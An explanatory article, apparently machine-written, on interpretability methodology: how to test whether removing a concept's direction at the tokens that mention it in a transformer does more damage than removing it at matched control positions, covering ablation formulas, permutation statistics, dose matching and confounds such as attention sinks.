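# Site specificity in transformer interpretability: is a concept needed at the tokens that mention it, or at any matched set of positions?

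## What does it mean for a model to need a concept at its mentions?

Ablation is a standard experiment in interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The researcher removes or replaces part of a language model's internal state while the model runs, and measures how much worse the model then performs. Often the thing to remove is a concept, such as a particular object or a sentiment. Because a language model keeps a separate internal state for each piece of text in its input, the researcher must also choose where in the text to remove the concept. The natural choice is the words that mention it. Site specificity is the question of whether removing the concept there hurts performance more than removing it at an equal number of other places.

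A short prompt is enough to set up the problem:

> The violin and the piano arrived on Monday. Ana chose the piano and Ben chose the violin. When Ben plays, his right hand moves the

A competent model should continue with "bow". If Ben had chosen the piano, it should continue with "keys".

### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If every word here is one token, the prompt has 28 positions. The violin is mentioned at positions 2 and 18, and the piano at positions 5 and 13. The prompt's last sentence is about the violin but doesn't name it.

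At each position the model starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector may be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between layers. What one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them deletes it.

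A layer has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the arithmetic for both. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h(t) for the state at position t, a single attention head does this:

h(t) ← h(t) + Σ a(t,s) W h(s), summed over positions s ≤ t

The weights a(t,s) add up to one and set how much position t takes from each position s. The matrix W determines which part of the state at s the head copies, and in what form it arrives. The MLP then does this:

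h(t) ← h(t) + MLP(h(t))

Only attention uses the states of other positions. The MLP works on one position at a time, so it can transform what is already at position 21 ("Ben") but cannot bring in information from position 18.

The limit s ≤ t is characteristic of decoder-only models, the GPT-like models that generate text by predicting the next token. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. The state at position 1 therefore contains nothing about the violin at any layer, while the state at position 28 can draw on the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from position 28, where the last layer's state yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because "violin" occurs only at positions 2 and 18, any information about violins at position 28 came through attention, either directly from those positions or by way of others.

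### Concept directions

Many interpretability researchers assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in the residual stream. If d is a unit vector in the violin direction, the dot product h(t)·d measures how strongly h(t), the state at position t, represents the violin.

The simplest way to find d is the difference of means. The researcher runs the model on texts that feature violins and on texts that do not, averages the states in each group, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length one. A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell the two groups of states apart, and its weights give a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to rebuild each of the model's states from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The researcher then looks for the entry (a "latent") that responds to violins. *AxBench* (Wu,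 Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on two Gemma-2 models. Difference of means was among the best at detecting concepts, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either detection or steering (pushing the model's output towards a concept). *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the conclusion about steering, so that part of the ranking is not settled.

Different methods of finding a concept's direction can agree closely. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction from negative to positive sentiment in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The difference of means and a logistic-regression probe gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The choice of method can still matter for causal work. In a different model, Pythia-1.4b, they swapped the sentiment component between pairs of real film-review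 phrases. The swap moved the model's preference between a positive and a negative answer by 47% with a direction trained to produce that effect, but by 27.5% with the difference of means. Ablating a poorly fitted direction makes the effect look smaller than it should.

Where the researcher collects the states also matters. Tigges and colleagues used the states at adjectives, while Wu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of their texts. A direction fitted only at the word "violin" may describe the concept well there but less well at other tokens to which attention has copied it.

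### Removing a direction at a set of positions

Given a direction d and a set of positions S, directional ablation does the following for each t in S:

h(t) ← h(t) − (h(t)·d) d

The dot product measures how much of the violin direction is in the state, and the subtraction removes that amount. Afterwards h(t)·d is zero and everything at right angles to d is unchanged. The size of the change is |h(t)·d|, so a state with little of the violin direction in it barely changes. With S = {2, 18}, the researcher removes the violin direction at the tokens that mention the violin.

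Published experiments differ in their choice of S. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how models represent facts, uses every position as S and ablates at every layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) deletes a concept's component only at the final 12 positions of a prompt. The choice of layers is separate. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes a direction from layer 40 and removes it at all 80 layers, because later layers can write the component back if it is removed at only one.

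Setting the component to zero is a convention, and zero may be an unusual value for the model. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) instead replaces the component with m, its average over ordinary text, so the formula becomes h(t) ← h(t) − ((h(t)·d) − m) d.

A blunter option is to replace the whole state at each position in S with zeros, an average state, or the state from some other input. That removes the violin from position 18 along with everything else there, including the information that the word is a noun and that Ben chose the thing it names. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways such a replacement does harm. Deletion is the loss of information the model was using. Spoofing occurs when the new value carries information of its own, which leads the model to treat the input as a different one or leaves it with contradictory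 signals. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On a task where GPT-2 small must supply the right name in a sentence, this constant did 11% as much damage as zeros and 33% as much as the mean, for the median component. They replaced the outputs of attention heads and MLPs, not states at chosen positions, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, most of the harm from zeroing may have little to do with lost information, which is a good reason to prefer the narrower directional formula when the question is about one concept.

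Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another, which gives more control over what a whole-state replacement changes. Suppose a second prompt has Ana choose the violin and Ben the piano, so that the right continuation is "keys". The researcher runs the model on this prompt, saves the state at position 18, and then runs the original prompt with the saved state substituted at that position. The two states differ almost only in the instrument, so any shift from "bow" to "keys" is due to that difference.

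### Necessity and sufficiency

Both kinds of intervention need a readout, the output quantity used to measure the damage. Here it could be the log-probability of "bow", or the logit of "bow" minus the logit of "keys". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference because it cancels anything that raises or lowers both logits by the same amount. They add that the difference can also change because the wrong answer's logit changed, so they advise checking each answer separately.

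A state is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the readout worse, and sufficient if inserting or restoring it produces the behaviour. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching states from an altered prompt into the original tests necessity, and patching them from the original into the altered prompt tests sufficiency. Neither result implies the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the common inference from "intervening here changes the behaviour" to "this is the mechanism", because other pathways may produce the behaviour equally well.

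In the violin prompt, a model could get to "bow" from position 18, which ties the violin to Ben, or in principle from position 2 by elimination, since two instruments arrived and Ana chose the piano. If a model had both routes, removing the violin at either position alone would not break the answer, and a researcher who tested the positions one by one would conclude that neither was necessary. Removing it at both would break the answer, so the set S should hold all the mentions at once. Later parts of the model can also make up for an ablated part, which is called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which self-repair restored about 70% of the lost effect. A small drop in the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model was not using what the researcher removed.

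Whether a concept is needed also depends on what is measured. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) removed features from inputs where a relation between words was present and measured whether a probe still detected the relation. It states that this shows nothing about the tokens the model would predict. A probe can stop detecting a concept while the model still gives the same answer.

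### Which direction, and where

D(S, d) is the drop in the readout when a researcher removes direction d at the positions in S. V is the set of positions that mention the violin, {2, 18}, and M is a set matched to V at least in size, so it contains two other positions. We can then define three terms exactly.

- The effect is **site-specific** if D(V, violin) is larger than D(M, violin).
- It is **site-general** if the two are about equal.
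- It is **concept-specific** if D(V, violin) is larger than D(V, piano), or larger than the drop from some other control direction removed at the same two positions.

An effect can be specific to a concept without being specific to the positions that mention it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the violin direction at positions 2 and 18 lowers the log-probability of "bow" by 3, while removing the piano direction there lowers it by 0.2. This comparison changes the direction but not the positions, and it shows that the effect is clearly concept-specific. Testing site specificity requires removing the same direction at other positions. If removing the violin direction at positions 19 and 21, the full stop and the later "Ben", also lowers the log-probability by 3, the effect is site-general with respect to that pair. The first comparison could not have shown this because it tested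 only positions 2 and 18.

Several recent experiments give good evidence that a particular direction matters, but none about the positions at which it matters. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) took 25 prompts that the model Minerva-7B answered falsely and removed the direction for the false answer at every position, over a band of layers. This corrected 11 of the answers and made 3 worse. Three control directions, including a random one and one belonging to an unrelated token, corrected none. Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at every token and layer, which cut the logit difference by 71%, compared with less than 1% for random directions. Both results are concept-specific, but because S was the whole prompt in each, neither can be classified as site-specific or site-general.

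Random directions are an easy control to beat because, in a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction has almost no overlap with any given state, so removing it changes little. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that removing the concept direction reduced the internal separation between texts with and without a concept at about 2,550 times the median rate for a random direction. That figure excludes cases where removing the concept direction brought no reduction. High-dimensional geometry partly explains why the ratio is so large. The piano direction is a more demanding comparison because it represents a real concept in the same prompt.

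Finding no damage is ambiguous too. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), removing a single concept direction from Ouro, a model that runs its input through the same layers repeatedly, left all 42 correct answers intact. Removing the ten directions that best reconstructed each state, during the second pass alone, left 6 of the 42 correct. The single direction evidently did not capture everything the model relied on, and removing it at other positions would not have fixed that.

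A different experimental design keeps the operation fixed and varies its position in the sentence. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses this design in one experiment, making the same kind of random replacement at four positions in turn. The effects differ in sign between positions.

### Why the mentions may not be the place

Site specificity seems natural to expect, but it can fail because earlier layers may have copied a concept to other tokens before the ablation. Suppose a prompt mentions "violin" at positions 2 and 18, and a researcher removes the violin direction at both positions at layer 20 of a 40-layer model. If the model still answers "bow", perhaps it never used the concept. Or perhaps attention heads in the first 19 layers had already copied "violin" from position 18 to "Ben" at position 21, and the later layers read it from there. Elhage and colleagues suspected early on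 that the residual stream at one token often reserves space for information about other tokens, and Tigges and colleagues found sentiment stored at commas, which have no sentiment of their own.

In Armstrong's experiment, swapping the state of a single token can look decisive or nearly irrelevant depending on the layer. Armstrong fixed a model's one-word answer to a first question, "Yes" or "No", and measured how it shifted the answer to a second. The two versions of the conversation differ only in that token, so the whole effect must start there. Swapping the token's state between versions at the first stage carries over all of the effect. Swapping it deeper in the model carries over less and less, because information about the answer has already reached later positions. The decline begins 35–65% of the way through the layers in the Qwen models and 15–30% of the way through in the Llama,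 Gemma and Mistral models.

Ablating at the mentions from the first layer onwards prevents some of this, because no head can then copy the violin direction out of positions 2 and 18. But the word "violin" also adds information outside d, such as its links to orchestras or to wood and strings. Attention can carry that information to position 21, where an MLP might rebuild the concept from it. If early ablation does ruin the answer, it shows that the information had to pass through the mentions to reach position 28, but not that the model used it at the mentions.

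## How is the comparison between positions run?

The comparison removes one concept's direction from the same prompt several times, each time at a different set of positions. In the violin prompt, the sets are the two tokens that mention the violin, the two that mention the piano, and random pairs of other tokens. The direction, layers and formula stay the same, so any difference in damage comes from the choice of positions.

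### Marking the mentions

A mention is any token that names the concept or forms part of a name for it, so if the tokenizer splits a name, every piece counts. Suppose the prompt had "Stradivarius" in place of "violin" and the tokenizer split it into four pieces. Ablating only the last piece would not be enough, even though it is the only one of the four whose state can draw on the whole name. "Strad" already narrows down the concept a good deal, and later positions can attend to it directly.

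In "Ben chose the violin and tuned it", the token "it" refers to the violin without naming it. Whether to count such pronouns as mentions is a judgement call, which the researcher has to make before seeing any results. A pronoun that is not counted as a mention should not serve as a control position either. The model may well have copied information about the violin to "it", so using that token as a control could understate how much the mentions differ from other positions. It is also sensible to exclude the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The remaining positions are eligible as controls.

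The position numbers also have to be right. Many tokenizers add a start token, which shifts every position by one. Code that doesn't account for this would ablate the articles in front of "violin" at positions 2 and 18, without raising an error. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a comparable mistake in existing code for ablating attention heads. The code was meant to zero one head but zeroed a slice of the output in which all the heads were already mixed. The effects it measured in GPT-2 small were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Huang's own code runs automatic tests to confirm that only the requested part changes. The equivalent test for positions is that h(t)·d is zero at the chosen positions and that, at the first ablated layer, the states at all other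 positions are unchanged.

### Choosing the layers and the direction

The researcher should settle both on a separate set of prompts. If the researcher picks the layer where ablation at the mentions does the most damage and reports that damage on the same prompts, the comparison will favour the mentions, because the layer wasn't chosen to suit the controls. Huang guarded against this kind of bias by choosing heads on 100 examples and measuring their effects on another 100.

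The best layer may differ between positions. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) tracks how clearly a concept stands out at each layer, but by default only at the final token, and acknowledges that its results may not apply to concepts stored elsewhere. It cites work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found harmfulness at the last token of an instruction and refusal at the last token of the text that follows it. The layer where the violin is easiest to detect at the final token may therefore be too late for an ablation at position 2.

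If a direction fitted at the mentions fits other tokens badly, the control ablations will look harmless even if the model needs the concept there. *intentional control of internal states in gemma 3 27b*, a post on the LessWrong forum, built concept vectors in two ways. One used the states at the start of the assistant's turn. The other used the states at the concept word in four short sentence templates, minus the average for baseline words. The vectors from the concept word were more similar to the model's states on text about the concept that never named it. So a direction fitted at mentions can work away from them, though the researcher should check this for each concept.

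### Three ablations and two contrasts

E(S) is the readout lost when the researcher removes the violin direction at the positions in S:

E(S) = log p("bow") in the intact model − log p("bow") after the ablation at S

This is D(S, violin) with the direction omitted from the notation. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a loss of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

V is {2, 18}, as before, and P is the set of piano mentions, {5, 13}. R₁ to R_K are random sets, each with two eligible control positions. The comparison yields two contrasts:

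- own minus random = E(V) − the mean of E(R₁), …, E(R_K)
- own minus other = E(V) − E(P)

The random sets show what happens at a typical pair of tokens, but matching the number of tokens doesn't make two sets alike in other ways. A random pair might be a comma and "on". The piano's mentions are usually the stricter comparison, because "piano" is also a noun for an instrument that somebody in the story chose.

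Log-probability is a better measure here than accuracy. Huang tested GPT-2 small on a word-copying task, where it got 99.5% of the answers right, and on arithmetic, where it got none right, so accuracy could not fall. On the copying task, an ablation could sharply reduce the model's confidence without changing its top answer. Log-probability showed losses on both tasks.

### What the piano's mentions can test

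"Ablate at another concept's mentions" can describe two different experiments. In one, the researcher removes the violin direction at the piano's mentions, as E(P) does. This differs from the own-mention condition only in where the direction is removed, so the comparison tests whether the place matters.

The researcher can instead remove the piano direction at the piano's mentions. This deletes a concept that the model probably represents, at the tokens that name it, and so measures the harm of losing any concept. This is useful, but it changes both the direction and the positions. If the model still produces "bow", the reason could be either that the output did not depend on the piano concept or that it did not depend on anything at positions 5 and 13.

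*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* tests which direction matters for a correct answer in an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B, and in two models that run some or all of their layers repeatedly, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. Each model received prompts that it already answered correctly. The experiment removed the direction of the concept the answer depended on (the "argument"), of the answer itself, or of an unrelated word, and counted the answers that stayed correct.

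| Direction removed | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument concept | 26 of 36 | 30 of 42 | 17 of 28 |
| Answer | 19 of 36 | 8 of 42 | 0 of 28 |
| Unrelated word | 36 of 36 | 42 of 42 | 28 of 28 |

Every condition used the same prompts, so we can compare the conditions prompt by prompt. McNemar's exact test, which *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses for its ablations, counts only the prompts whose outcome differs between two conditions. In Qwen3.6-27B, ten answers failed when the argument direction was removed but not when the unrelated one was, and none showed the reverse pattern. If the two removals were equally harmful, a ten-to-zero split one way or the other would occur about once in 500 times.

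This is good evidence that the argument's direction matters. But each ablation acted at every token of the prompt, so the result alone does not show which position matters.

Removing an unrelated word also disturbs the model fairly little. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, removing the direction of an unrelated token changed 3 of 25 outputs, while removing the direction of the false answer changed 22. Removing the direction of the true answer changed 12 and corrected none. This last control is more persuasive because it disturbed the model noticeably without producing the effect.

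### Crossing direction, position and question

The full design tests both directions at both sets of positions, with one question about each instrument, which makes eight combinations. The second question is "When Ana plays, her right hand moves the", and the correct continuation is "keys". The losses below are invented. Each is the drop in log-probability of the correct answer to the question at the head of the column.

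| Direction removed | Positions | Loss on Ben's question (nats) | Loss on Ana's question (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | Violin's mentions | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Violin | Piano's mentions | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Piano | Violin's mentions | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Piano | Piano's mentions | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Removing the violin at its own mentions ruins Ben's answer but not Ana's, while removing the piano at its own mentions ruins Ana's but not Ben's. This pattern, which cognitive neuroscientists call a double dissociation, rules out the explanation that one question is simply more fragile than the other or one ablation more destructive.

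However, those two ablations also differ in direction, so the same double dissociation would appear even if position made no difference. The evidence about position comes from comparing rows with the same direction. Moving the violin ablation from the violin's mentions to the piano's reduces the loss on Ben's question from 2.5 to 0.3, and moving the piano ablation from the piano's mentions to the violin's reduces the loss on Ana's question from 2.4 to 0.3. Neither pair of positions is sensitive to ablation in general, since each matters only for its own concept. In a site-general model, the two violin rows would be nearly identical, and so would the two piano rows.

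Each text is paired with both questions because a model may represent both facts and use only one. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, gave three small models sentences such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue", varied both colours, and asked about either person, which also makes eight conditions. Part of a model's internal state depended on how the two colours combined. In the middle layers, 82–94% of that part (measured as squared length) was the same whichever person the question concerned. If a model treats the instruments similarly, it still represents the piano while answering about Ben, and removing the piano is harmless only because the question doesn't require it. Shu's interventions changed the state at the query rather than at the mentions, so they don't test site specificity.

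Testing on a second task can also overturn a conclusion. On a copying task, Huang found that ablating one of five selected heads at a time reduced performance by an average of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 per head across 1,000 random sets of five. But the same heads mattered for arithmetic too. The difference between their effects on the two tasks was 0.139 nats (p = 0.078 against random heads), and in a larger repeat it fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The selected heads clearly mattered more than random ones, but the larger repeat did not support the claim that they mattered specifically for copying.

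The strength of the ablation can also change the result. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a double dissociation between two ways of disturbing a model's states. Changing their angle harmed general next-word prediction far more than changing their length did, while changing their length did more harm to subject–verb agreement. At one strength, changing the length lowered agreement accuracy by 20.4 points and changing the angle lowered it by 1.6, a ratio of almost 13. At twice that strength, the drops were 33.5 and 12.4 points, a ratio of less than 3. A researcher who ablates at only one strength, or over only one range of layers, may overstate how separate two concepts are.

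### A worked example

This example uses only the violin direction and Ben's question, in a longer prompt with two mentions of the violin, two of the piano and 30 eligible control positions. The losses are again invented.

| | Site-specific pattern (nats) | Site-general pattern (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the violin's mentions | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Loss at the piano's mentions | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Mean loss at random pairs | 0.2 | 2.4 |
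| Own minus other | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Own minus random | 2.3 | 0.1 |

If the intact model gives "bow" a probability of 0.6, a loss of 2.5 nats reduces it to about 0.05. In the site-specific pattern, ablation at a typical random pair reduces it only to about 0.49.

The mean might hide a few random pairs that do as much damage as the mentions. Thirty positions make 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, few enough to try them all. If none of them does as much as 2.5 nats of damage, the mentions rank first among 436 pairs, which gives a p-value of 1/436, or about 0.002. In the site-general pattern, many random pairs would do as much damage as the mentions. If 180 did, the p-value would be 181/436, or about 0.42.

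With more mentions, trying every set becomes impractical. Six mentions and 30 control positions allow 593,775 control sets, so the researcher might draw 1,000 at random. If b of the m draws do at least as much damage as the mentions, the obvious estimate of the p-value is b/m. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this estimate produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, b/m rejects a true null hypothesis 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. They recommend (b + 1)/(m + 1), which counts the set of mentions along with the random sets. The difference matters most in large searches. If a researcher tested 100 concepts at 40 layers with 1,000 draws each, b/m would give about four p-values of exactly zero even if no effect existed.

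### Mixed pairs

A subtler problem with 1/436 is that the calculation above left out 60 pairs that a randomisation test should count. The test assumes that if being a mention made no difference, any 2 of the 32 positions could equally well have been labelled as the mentions. Of the 496 possible pairs, one is the real pair of mentions, 435 contain only control positions, and the 60 omitted pairs combine a mention with a control position.

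Suppose, for example, that a single position causes all the damage, for reasons that have nothing to do with violins. Two labels placed at random would land on it 1 time in 16. Whenever they did, no pair of control positions could match the loss, so the researcher would report a p-value of 1/436 far more often than the 1 time in 436 it implies. Hemerik and Goeman (2017), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, trace this sort of failure to an incomplete set of rearrangements. They prove that the test is valid when the rearrangements form a mathematical group, as the full set of relabellings does, and warn that otherwise it can give false positives far too often.

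So the researcher should ablate at the mixed pairs as well. *How do my distributions differ?*, a paper on permutation tests, recommends trying all the rearrangements where possible. The count then already includes the real arrangement, so no correction is needed. If ablating at any other pair loses less than 2.5 nats, the p-value is 1/496. If ablating at one mention accounts for the whole loss, the 31 pairs that contain it all lose about 2.5 nats, and the p-value is 31/496, or 1/16. The evidence for site specificity is then much weaker than it seemed at 1/436, even though the two contrasts haven't changed.

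### Why prompts are the unit

A p-value of 1/496 from one prompt shows that the violin's mentions are unusual among the positions in that text, but the text might be odd, or the model might process violins unusually. More random sets would only describe the same prompt more precisely. To draw a conclusion about prompts in general, the researcher has to calculate the contrasts separately for each of many prompts and look at how the contrasts vary between prompts.

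Treating a thousand ablations in one prompt as independent measurements would be what biologists call pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found this mistake in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed experiments that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. Ten pups from one treated mother do not amount to ten treated mothers, so the right unit to replicate was the parent, but only 22% of the experiments had done so.

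A few prompts can provide stronger evidence than any number of draws. Suppose that in each of ten independent prompts, the loss at the mentions is above the median loss for all pairs in that prompt. If being a mention made no difference, the probability of this would be at most 1 in 1,024.

The prompts have to be independent, so ten versions of the violin prompt with different names don't count as ten prompts. Shu treats all variants of one prompt as a single group and calculates uncertainty over groups. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates most of its statistics within clusters of related prompts and then across clusters. One of its test sets has 195 items in 75 clusters. The paper acknowledges that some of its ablation results used individual items instead, which gave about two and a half times as many nominal observations as clustering would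 have.

A claim of site generality needs many prompts too. A p-value of 0.42 from one prompt does not show that the mentions and the random pairs are equally important, since the test may have missed a real difference. The researcher should decide in advance the largest difference that would count as none, say 0.3 nats, and check that the whole confidence interval for own minus random, calculated over prompts, lies within that margin.

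## What must be matched besides the number of positions?

Removing a direction at two positions in every condition can still change the states by different amounts, because the ablation removes only as much of the direction as each state contains. Suppose the violin component is 6.0 at the violin's mentions and 0.5 at a typical random token (invented numbers). The ablation then changes the state at each mention twelve times as much as the state at each control position. If it also does more damage at the mentions, the larger change alone could be the reason. The dose at position t is the size of this change, |h(t)·d|.

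In the site-specific pattern of the worked example, the loss was 2.5 nats at the mentions and 0.2 nats at random pairs. With these components, the total doses are 12.0 and 1.0. The loss per unit of dose is therefore almost the same, at 0.21 nats for the mentions and 0.20 nats for the random pairs.

Adjusting for dose, the size of the change, can reverse a result. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, compared the most rarely active latents of a sparse autoencoder with similar latents from a random control dictionary. Removing the trained latents had about 0.68 times the effect of removing the control latents. After Noël divided each effect by its dose, the ratio was 1.69. Both results were statistically significant and came from the same latents.

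Random directions are an extreme case of mismatched dose. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the ratio between concept and random directions was about 2,550, and doubling the model's width roughly doubled it, whatever the concept.

### Three ways to deal with unequal doses

One remedy is to make every perturbation the same size. The researcher could subtract 6.0 units of the violin direction at each control position too, which would take its component there from 0.5 to −5.5. This pushes the component past zero instead of removing it, possibly to a value the model never produces. The comparison therefore measures sensitivity, that is, whether a push of a given size along the violin direction does more harm at the mentions than elsewhere. Subtracting only 0.5 everywhere avoids such values but leaves most of the violin component in place at the mentions. It is better to try several sizes at both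 sets of positions and compare the two curves of harm against size.

Dividing the loss by the dose takes less computation, but it assumes the loss is proportional to the dose. Noël measured effects with the KL divergence, which compares the model's predictions before and after the ablation. For small changes, this grows roughly with the square of the dose, so dividing by the dose still gives the larger intervention an advantage.

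Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used size-matched controls to compare latents rather than positions. They had five models answer questions with and without written reasoning, and found the latents that were active at the answer position in both cases. Removing these shared latents lowered the probability of the answer almost as much as removing an equal number of the strongest latents. Removing other latents, chosen so that the total change had a similar length, barely lowered it. The size of the change alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of the shared latents. However, the experiment doesn't test site specificity, because every ablation took place at the answer position.

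The second remedy is to choose control positions where the violin direction is strong but the token does not name the violin. In a longer text these might include "orchestra" or "strings", or "Ben" if attention has copied information about the violin there. This tests whether the mentions matter more than other positions that represent the violin just as strongly. Such positions may be scarce, and they are not a random sample, since the model may have copied the information to "Ben" because later layers use it there. If ablation at "Ben" does as much damage as ablation at "violin", the model may use the concept wherever it is strongly represented, whether or not the token names it. That result would not show that ablation at any two tokens would do the same damage.

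Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, matched latents on strength in a similar way. They studied latents that respond to a single word and its variants. They removed each latent wherever it was active and measured how much the logit of its word fell. Each control was a latent that was not specific to a single word and whose mean activation was within a factor of two of the studied latent's. Across seven combinations of model and dictionary, removing the single-word latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 layers.

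A factor of two still leaves some room for dose to matter, but even the quarter of single-word latents with the weakest activations did more damage than controls of similar strength. Noël applied the same detection method to one layer of Gemma-2-2B and found fewer than half as many single-word latents, but did not dispute the causal result. The causal experiment is evidence that these latents matter for their own words, but it doesn't isolate the effect of position because a latent and its control are active at different tokens.

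The third remedy is to replace the whole state at each chosen position. The size of the intervention then no longer depends on the strength of the violin direction, although some replacements may still be further from the original state than others. This measures how much the answer depends on anything stored at those positions, so it can show that position 18 matters without showing that the violin concept matters there.

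### The risk of matching too closely

A good objection to matching on dose at all is that the mentions may be special because they hold a strong violin component, which early layers write there and later layers read. If every control position has an equally strong component, the comparison removes the difference it was supposed to test. Epidemiologists call this overadjustment. For example, comparing smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs are equally damaged would hide most of the harm that smoking does.

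Both comparisons, with random positions and with positions where the concept is equally strong, are worth reporting because they test different things. Suppose the loss is 2.5 nats at the mentions, 0.2 at random pairs of positions, and 2.3 at positions that don't mention the violin but have an equally strong violin component. The mentions then matter much more than typical tokens, and the strength of the concept there accounts for nearly all of the difference. If the loss at the equally strong positions were only 0.4 nats, something else about the mentions would have to account for most of the difference.

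A researcher who reported only the matched comparison would call the first case site-general, while one who reported only the random pairs could not tell the two cases apart. A claim of site specificity should therefore state what the control positions had in common with the mentions.

### Distance from the answer

An ablation near the end of a prompt may do more damage than one near the start, whatever the tokens are. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured how strongly positions influence one another in Qwen3-8B. For a position t at layer ℓ and a position t′ at or after it, they calculated

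E(t, t′) = ‖∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)‖²

The derivative describes how a very small change to the state at t alters the final layer's state at t′. Its squared size is called the Jacobian energy.

A small share of position pairs held most of the energy. In many of the 400 strongest pairs in each layer (roughly the top 13%), t′ was the same position as t or close to it, especially in later layers. The rest involved a few unusual positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. The paper is a self-described work in progress and shows these patterns in a heatmap but doesn't plot energy against distance, so it offers no correction factor. The energy also covers small changes in every direction, whereas an ablation makes a large change in one direction.

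Still, distance from the final position could easily bias the violin comparison. The violin is mentioned 26 and 10 tokens before that position, and nine of the 23 eligible control tokens are closer to it than either mention. Those nine could inflate the control loss in later layers and hide a real site-specific effect. Tokens before a concept's first mention lower the average control loss instead, because they cannot contain information about the concept.

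The piano's mentions, 23 and 15 tokens before the end, are a reasonable match. A researcher can improve the match by swapping the instruments in half the prompts, so that each concept appears equally often at each distance from the end across the set.

A few positions have unusually wide influence, and distance does not identify them. The researcher could also match on the Jacobian energy from each eligible position to the final position. This again risks overadjustment, since a mention may be influential because of what it names.

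### Token class and frequency

"Violin" is a fairly uncommon noun. Twelve of the 23 eligible control tokens are function words or punctuation marks, and only "hand" is a common noun. A random pair may therefore differ from the mentions in ways unrelated to violins.

Cho and colleagues found that removing a single-word latent lowered the logit of its word by an average of 0.063 for content nouns, 0.220 for function words and 0.522 for numbers. These figures measure each latent's effect on its own word, so they don't predict how much ablation at "the" would affect "bow", but they suggest that an unmatched token class could bias the comparison in either direction.

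*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) handles this problem for MLP neurons in a model trained on code. It sorts positions into 20 groups by token class (such as keyword or identifier) and fifth of the prompt, then measures each neuron's usual level and spread within each group. With coarser groups, the method linked a different set of neurons to a Python construct, with a median overlap with the original sets of between 0.73 and 0.87. Token class affected the sets more than place in the prompt did.

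The same grouping could work for control positions in English, with classes such as nouns, names, verbs, function words and punctuation. A 28-token prompt is too short to supply matches in every group, so this would require longer prompts. Without them, mentions of the piano remain the best available control, and the two words are broadly similar in frequency.

### First tokens and attention sinks

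Many language models put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is. Such a position is called an attention sink, and its state can differ greatly from those at other positions. Noël found that a released sparse autoencoder reconstructed the state at the start token with a cosine similarity of only 0.44, compared with about 0.93 elsewhere. Including the start token in the average lowered the autoencoder's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5, far worse than predicting the average state.

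One such token can distort the random condition. In the worked example with 30 control positions, each position belongs to 29 of the 435 random pairs. If ablating one sink added 6 nats of loss to each of its pairs, the mean over all pairs would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 nats, while the median would barely change. A much larger loss at the sink could completely hide a site-specific effect. The researcher should exclude the start token and any other positions that have state vectors with unusually large norms or receive unusual amounts of attention, and should set the exclusion rule before measuring any losses.

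### Adjacent positions

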